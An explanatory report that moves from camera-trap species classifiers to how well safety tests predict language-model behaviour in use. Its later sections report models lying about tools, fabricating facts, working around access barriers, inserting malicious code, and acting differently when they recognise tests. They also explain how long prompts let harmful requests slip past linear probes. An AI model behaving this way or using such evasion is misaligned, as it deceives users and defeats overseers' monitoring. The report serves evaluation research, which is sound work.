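2. It trains the model on the labelled training pictures from all periods so far.
3. It tests the model on the next period, which supplied no training pictures.
4. It adds that period's training pictures and repeats the process.

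A random split would put pictures from all seasons in the training set, which would hide any loss caused by change over time. The table shows averages for 20 cameras, chosen to cover the range from easy to hard.

| Training at the camera | Average score on test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on past periods | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on past periods | 82.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on all periods | 90.4% |

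At all 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning did worse than no training. One cause was that some species had far more pictures than others. At an average camera in the benchmark, the two most common species had about 4,500 pictures between them, 71% of the total, while the two rarest had about 49. Training on such data can make a network worse at recognising the rare species. The score counts every species equally, so this lowers it more than it would lower ordinary accuracy.

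The other cause was change between periods in the scenery and in which animals came past. But change cannot explain everything. When the team trained on pictures from all periods, which removes most of the difference between training and test data, plain fine-tuning still did worse than no training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

The improved version combines two repairs. The first, balanced softmax, changes the quantity that training minimises to

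$$-\log \frac{n_y\, e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{s_c}},$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* is the network's score for species *c*, *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of training pictures of it, and *y* is the right answer. The formula already includes how common each species is, so the network doesn't have to learn it. In use, the program leaves the counts out, and common species get no advantage. This is close to building the species-mix correction into the training.

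The second repair, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, which limits how much of its earlier training the model can lose. On a set of 20 cameras with training pictures from all periods, plain fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. The combination beat the original model at 474 of the 546 cameras, compared with 332 for plain fine-tuning.

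Those results used pictures from every period, which no project has in advance. When the model could learn only from past pictures, the gains were uneven. At the six cameras where BioCLIP 2 had scored lowest without training, the improved method added between 10 and 27 points. Of the six cameras where it had scored highest, four lost accuracy, and the average change across all six was about minus two points. A project that labels a local sample first can avoid this by not training the model where it already does well.

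Three further adjustments raised the average at another 50 cameras above the improved method's 79.8%. Raising the model's scores for species that were missing or rare in the recent pictures gave 83.7%, and averaging the new weights with the original ones gave 83.2%. Going back to a model from an earlier period, which may have been from a similar season, gave 86.1%. Jeon and colleagues chose the best setting or model each time using labels from the future test periods, so these figures are upper limits. Nobody has yet shown how to make those choices in advance.

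### Correcting a count

Projects often need to know how common a species is, and can tolerate mistakes on single pictures if they can correct the total. The correction needs two error rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of pictures without the species that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged pictures are a mixture of hits and false alarms:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{true share} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

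Solving this for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a species appears in 5% of the pictures at a new site, where the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. In 1,000 pictures, it flags 35 of the 50 that show the species and 95 of the 950 that don't, which is 13% of all the pictures. At its home sites, its sensitivity was 0.95 and its specificity was 0.98.

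| Rates used in the correction | Calculation | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% |
| Home sites | (0.13 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.93 | About 12% |
| Local | (0.13 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.60 | 5% |

Correcting with home-site rates removes hardly any of the error. Updating only one of the rates can increase the error. For example, using the local sensitivity with the home specificity gives 0.11 ÷ 0.68, or 16%. Specificity matters most for a rare species, because nearly every picture lacks the species and could cause a false alarm.

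Even local error rates are uncertain. If they come from 400 random local pictures, of which 20 show the species, the corrected share is 5% with a margin of about five points. Counting the species in those 400 hand-labelled pictures also gives 5%, but with a margin of only about two points. The formula is therefore a poor use of a small random sample from the same archive. It is more useful when the labels come from another set of pictures with the same error rates but a different share of the species, such as those from the same camera a month earlier. The formula gives a negative share if the model flags fewer pictures than the false alarms alone should produce. That can happen by chance for a very rare species, but it can also mean that the error rates are wrong for the site.

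### From pictures to occupied sites

Many surveys report occupancy, the share of sites that a species uses. A single false detection can make an unused site look used. If a classifier wrongly flags one empty picture in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a site with 1,000 empty pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false detection.

Ecologists have long corrected for the opposite error, missing a species that is present. A standard occupancy model divides the survey into repeated visits, such as days. If an animal that uses a site is detected there on 30% of days, a three-day survey will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). The model estimates the daily detection rate from sites with repeated detections, then uses that rate to estimate how many of the apparently empty sites were in use.

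False positives inflate this calculation in two ways. They add sites where the species never was, and because such sites usually have only one or two detections, they make the species look hard to detect. This raises the estimated number of sites where it was present but missed. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* used public reports to estimate where wolves lived. A model that ignored false reports estimated occupancy near 100% in areas of medium and high habitat quality, and a rapid increase in the poorer areas that made up most of the region. A model that allowed for false reports gave lower estimates.

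The simplest such model, named after Royle and Link, has one daily detection rate for used sites and another for unused ones. It separates the two kinds of site by how often detections occur. The model fits the data equally well if the two labels are swapped, so the user has to specify that used sites have the higher rate.

*Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence* (2021) suggests using the recall and precision measured during a classifier's training to set the error rates in occupancy models. At a new site, this would repeat the mistake of correcting results with error rates from the home site, so estimating the rates from a local sample is safer.

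### Do the conclusions survive?

In *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates from machine learning*, Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) tested whether occupancy estimates stay accurate when a classifier replaces most of the human listening. They searched dawn recordings from 58 sites in Belize for howler monkeys. By checking more than 4,000 four-second clips, chosen in several ways, they confirmed monkeys at 32 sites, an occupancy of 0.55. They then tried to reproduce that figure using a standard occupancy model and far fewer checks, about ten clips per site in most versions.

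| Clips that people checked, every third day | Sites with confirmed monkeys | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 5 | 0.26 |
| The first of the day | 11 | 0.51 |
| The one with the highest classifier score | 21 | 0.57 |
| All with a score above 0.77 | 21 | 0.54 |

The estimate held up when people checked the clips that the classifier had scored highest. When they checked random clips, they found too few monkeys for the model to correct the total. Random checking is still right for measuring a classifier's accuracy, because the highest-scoring clips would misrepresent it.

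Models that allow for false positives were less predictable. With no human checks, the Royle–Link model gave an estimate of 0.56 at a score threshold of 0.77, but at thresholds below 0.25 it was wrong by as much as 0.45. At a very low threshold, a more elaborate version gave 0.97 or 0.16, depending on which clips people had checked. A project that didn't already know the right answer could not have told which settings to trust.

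Howler monkeys are a favourable case because they are loud and the classifier was good, with 85% recall and 92% precision at the 0.77 threshold. With a weaker classifier or a quieter animal, people would have to check many more clips to confirm each site. Katsis and colleagues suggest that false-positive models might then be the better choice.

The evidence for that is mixed. Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025), in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, built a model that uses the confidence scores to estimate which detections are false. In simulations, it was usually more accurate than models that ignored missed animals or false detections, and it fitted real BirdNET data from German farmland better. But it was no better than the simpler models at predicting where human observers had found the birds.

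## How well safety tests predict language-model behaviour in use

Ecologists can check a classifier on local examples from a new camera. A language model has no such examples before release, because nobody has used it yet, but its developer has people's conversations with the previous model. OpenAI has used such conversations to forecast how new models would behave, and has compared the forecasts with what the models did after release. These comparisons are the most direct evidence available on how well a safety evaluation predicts behaviour in use.

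### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they call deployment simulation:

1. A program draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
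3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grader, here another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The simulation adds only one new reply to each conversation, so it can't show how the user would have responded. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't clearly improve the forecasts.

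The study covered four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them from a two-week period shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The sample left out business customers, outside software that uses the models, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary use of ChatGPT.

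The team studied the three older models retrospectively, with the outcomes already known. For GPT-5.4, it filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Which rates would rise or fall

OpenAI already had a test for harmful content, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three changes of model. In 13 of these 27 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the existing test did so in seven (54%).

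Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. Every model passed all the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without these three cases, the simulation has a much smaller lead, with nine of ten predictions correct against seven of ten for the hard prompts. But the test's failure to distinguish between models on extremism is a real weakness, because the rate of extremist replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

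The forecasts of the rates themselves were also informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation partly reflects the wide range of rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would correlate strongly with the outcome.

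### The forecast that nothing changes

A much cheaper forecast is that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The team registered a rule for comparing the two forecasts before it saw the results. For a forecast *p* and *K* flagged replies among *N* real ones, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and lower is better. When two forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the one for the more common behaviour costs more. The table shows eight of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with rates per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures is also the no-change forecast.

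| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
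| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer to the real rate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer would most like to be warned about the large changes, but doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

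The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have won overall without "fabricated facts", and lost by a wide margin without "lying about tools". Williams and colleagues also corrected two errors in the rival forecasts' figures that had favoured the simulation. The simulation still beat the hard prompts at predicting rates (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this as confirmed because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

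The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was about 35 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The simulation drew on about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so the forecast rested on three or four flagged replies. With so few, chance could explain a real rate two or three times the forecast, but not one 21 times as high.

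The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it in simulated replies before that release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind the team knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period, so this single success is weak evidence of how often the audit would miss one.

### An unfaithful environment or changed conversations

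A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{rate on old conversations}}{\text{rate on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{rate on new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

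Both conversation rates on the right-hand side come from the simulation. The first factor therefore measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of a simulated environment that doesn't match the real one. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced the real one perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real product, and has since fixed this fault.

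Most of the camera-trap losses had the opposite cause. The classifier ran the same way at every site, but the pictures changed. However, the conversations in this study came from the same product a few weeks or months earlier, so the test was more like following one camera into the next season than moving to a new site. The small effect of changed conversations therefore doesn't show that language models cope well with new conditions. New tools or a different group of users would be a harder test, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would hold after such a change.

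Rates of misbehaviour varied a lot from week to week within one model's deployment. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The team had sampled conversations from long periods to get a broad mix, but now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

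Splitting the error this way is easier for a language model than for an animal classifier. A developer can run the same model on two sets of conversations at any time, whereas Ong and Høye had to photograph dead beetles on traps of several colours to change one cause of error at a time.

### Simulating tools

A program can replay a chat from its text alone, but a coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends network requests. The results of these actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

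Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could look at the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from some network services. A judge, also a language model, compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and picked the one it rated as real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

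The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still notice differences between simulated and real sessions. Even if a judge can't tell them apart, the simulated sessions may have the wrong rate of misbehaviour. As a more direct check, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4, where the simulated and real rates should match. OpenAI describes the difference as just about within the margin of error.

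By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 replayed Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and Sol received 73. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons for Astra. The card came out on the day Astra was released, so it could not compare the forecast with later use.

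### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Like the public photographs that moth researchers use in place of trap images, WildChat is plentiful and free but comes from different conditions.

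Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding this from graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 for the kinds of misbehaviour where they normally use it, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

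Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined where WildChat fails to predict misbehaviour in real use. About two thirds of its conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Researchers therefore can't rely on old chats to forecast an agent's behaviour, however many they have.

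### Who did the grading

OpenAI studied its own models with its own graders, and nobody outside the company can repeat the main test. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some errors. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies. The grader correctly flags eight of the ten, but it also wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the other replies, or about 20, so it reports a rate of 28 per 100,000. If the same thing happens after release, the forecast looks perfect, although both figures are nearly three times too high.

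OpenAI reported such false alarms in its system card for GPT-5.5, where it traced one poor score to translation requests that its rules allow even when the text contains forbidden content. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards. Their study is therefore good evidence about whether the graders' counts in simulation predict their counts in use, but weaker evidence about how often the models misbehave.

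### Detectors trained on short prompts

The closest parallel to a classifier at a new site is a program that monitors a language model for problems. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Running it takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers.

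Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot prompts asking Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The team then tested them on long prompts, made by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code. Harmless prompts made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

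| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge each prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

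The linear probe did reasonably well on short prompts and was useless on long ones. It gives each token a score and averages them:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the list of numbers for token *j*, *w* is the list of weights that the probe has learned, and *n* is the number of tokens. In an invented example, each harmful token scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above zero. A prompt of 200 tokens, half of them harmful, averages 2, so the probe flags it. The same 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 900,000 bring the average to about −0.999, and the prompt gets through.

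The third probe in the table calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. This works much like cropping a photograph to the animal, because the rest of the prompt no longer affects the score. Unlike cropping, it carries a greater risk of false alarms on longer prompts, which contain more runs that could score highly by chance. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

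Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. No detector was best on every test. The third probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, although its training set included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest to a full language model, much as a camera-trap project sends uncertain pictures to a person.

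### Lie detectors in unfamiliar settings

Other researchers have trained probes to tell when a model is lying. *Rift* (2026) reports that, on a small model, a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history without a mistake. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing it on new questions in that template is like testing a wildlife classifier on new animals in front of a familiar background. The paper acknowledges the problem and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

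Probes often fail when the kind of lie changes. They are usually scored with the measure Leick used for unknown moths, which here is the chance that a probe rates a lie as more deceptive than an honest answer (50% for guessing). *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on lies in a setting where the usual expectations were reversed scored about 28% on the five ordinary kinds, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

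A result so far below chance suggests that the probe has learned a feature that correlates with lying in one setting and with honesty in another. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several such shortcuts from earlier studies, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is. Format also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a well-known truth probe trained on bare factual statements can do poorly when the same model is holding a conversation.

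More varied training helps here, as it did for cameras in Borneo. In the Llama study, a probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each of them. This shows that one detector can cover many known settings, but not that it would work in a new one. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes another partial remedy, which is to reduce the model's internal activations to a few main directions that separate harmful from harmless characters. Probes trained on these directions transferred better than probes trained on the raw activations.

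Using several specialised detectors may be more practical. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved on a standard deception probe's score by 0.032 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the best single replacement, and by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, so the second figure is an upper limit. As with regional species lists, the user has to know roughly what to expect, so specialised detectors are little use against kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

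### The same models in differently built tests

If a model's tendency to misbehave were fixed, its rate of misbehaviour in one test would help predict its rate in another. The system card for Astra allows a rough check of this, because OpenAI ran the same two models through several families of test scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
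| Attacks a planted target outside its hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Receives a serious flag in replayed Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol in every row, so any of these tests would have predicted which model was better in the others, but not by how much. Astra's rate ranged from half of Sol's to zero. The rates also differ between tests by a factor of several hundred, partly because the tests measure different behaviours and partly because most of them put the model straight into a tempting situation that rarely arises in ordinary work. In the replayed tasks, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, so the ranking doesn't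 hold for every behaviour.

A comparison across companies supports the same conclusion. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, a tool by the AI company Anthropic that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings were in almost identical order (a rank correlation of 0.973). In *Accuracy on the Line*, classifiers likewise often kept their order at new sites although their scores fell.

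Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general quality that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. The second explanation would make the agreement much less reassuring. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have scored its own company's models too highly. Rankings on single kinds of misbehaviour were less stable. When Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with real use for five OpenAI models, the average rank correlation was 0.57, though models from one company are probably harder to tell apart.

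A model can behave well in one test scenario and badly in another that tests the same behaviour. In OpenAI's test with planted targets, Astra faced very hard hacking problems and never attacked anything outside its task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested much the same temptation by giving Astra hard hacking problems in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the rules more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the 12% may not hold for real systems either.

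## When the tested model can tell that it is being tested

GPT-6 Astra suspected that a test setting was simulated, and this has no counterpart in ecology. A species classifier does worse at a new site because the pictures differ. It cannot respond to being tested, because nothing in a photograph of a deer depends on whether somebody is scoring the answer. The text of a safety test, however, often shows that it is a test. A language model can detect this and act differently because of it, in which case the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

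Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three separate things. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, it may write unprompted that it is probably being tested, and it may behave differently because it has recognized a test. These can occur separately. A model might accurately label transcripts as tests or real use when asked but never consider the question while working, or it might write "this looks like a test" and then do what it would have done anyway.

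### Recognising a test when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), whose *EvalDetectBench* builds on it, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use. On the measure used for lie detectors, where guessing gives 0.5, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

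Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They started with 20 questions, four of them from the earlier study, and for each model chose up to five that best brought out its ability to recognize tests. One question was whether the interaction seemed to serve a real need. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among those from the same company.

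Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model notices while working, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model, had a much starker result. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real use, replayed conversations and six kinds of conventional test, including public and private ones. They gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work.

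| What they measured | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% (all kinds) |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 62–76% (alignment tests) |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so GPT-5.2 classified at most about 14% of the replayed conversations as tests.

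This is the best evidence that replaying avoids most of the problem, but the comparison was favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more natural than those by GPT or Gemini models, even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. A new model might therefore respond to signs that a different model wrote the earlier replies.

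Recognition of tests was near-perfect at OpenAI, but scores in *EvalDetectBench* ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, probably mostly because the transcripts differed. Li and colleagues had to use public transcripts for *EvalDetectBench*, including coding sessions that people chose to share, while OpenAI compared its tests with ordinary private traffic.

### Awareness or exam format

GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. This looks much like the error of a wildlife classifier that treats a dry gully as a sign of coyotes.

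Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this reading with probes trained on a model's internal activations. Earlier studies trained probes to separate benchmark questions from real chats, and took their success as a sign that the model represents whether it is being tested. But benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, which the probes could have been detecting instead. Devbunova had another model rewrite real requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and used four sets of prompts to vary layout and purpose separately. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

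| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in casual form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark form | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to recognise only the layout. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

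The right-hand column is weaker evidence that the model represents the purpose of a prompt. Devbunova split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so the result is equivalent to one from a familiar-site test. All the casual test material was opening lines from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether 37 models whose weights anyone can download could recognize evaluations. On 500 of the chat transcripts from the 2025 study, 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four sets of prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both no better than guessing, because these models had mostly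 been sorting transcripts by format.

The drop may exaggerate how little the models understand, because part of the low score comes from the material they were given. An opening line such as a remark about the weather gives no hint that it belongs to a test set, so nobody could classify it correctly from its content.

Larger models also seem to depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they thought a prompt was a test. In models with fewer than five billion weights, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial-looking details. In models with about 12 billion, this fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons were that the model remembered the benchmark or had worked out the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones, and a model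 with 12 billion weights is still small.

The sceptics have a good case that a probe's score doesn't prove a model understands its situation. But a test can mislead even without such understanding. If a model has learned to be more careful whenever a prompt looks like an exam, and every safety test looks like an exam, the tests will show careful behaviour that users mostly won't get. The test's validity depends on whether recognising it changes the model's behaviour, whatever the recognition is based on.

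### Saying so without being asked

Evaluators can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces where such remarks come from in OpenAI's o3 model. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant only to improve its abilities. That stage included no alignment tests, and the rate stayed at zero on tests of ability.

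Rates for other models vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite tests by the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one third. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives 14% for GPT-5. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

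These numbers come from different tests and graders, so they don't form a trend. Even within one company's tests, a change in the rate can be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes this mainly to more refusals and changes in how the model worded them.

Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no extreme misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment from the results, according to a passage of Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes.

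A model can recognise a test without writing about it, so a low rate of mentioning tests is not reassuring by itself. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, although probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models with scores above 0.7. A probe's reading on a prompt was almost useless for predicting whether the model would mention a test in its answer. Given Devbunova's findings, the probes may be partly detecting the format of the prompts.

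In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often in test-like settings than in real ones, as a harmless stand-in for behaving better under observation. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, but not how common it is.

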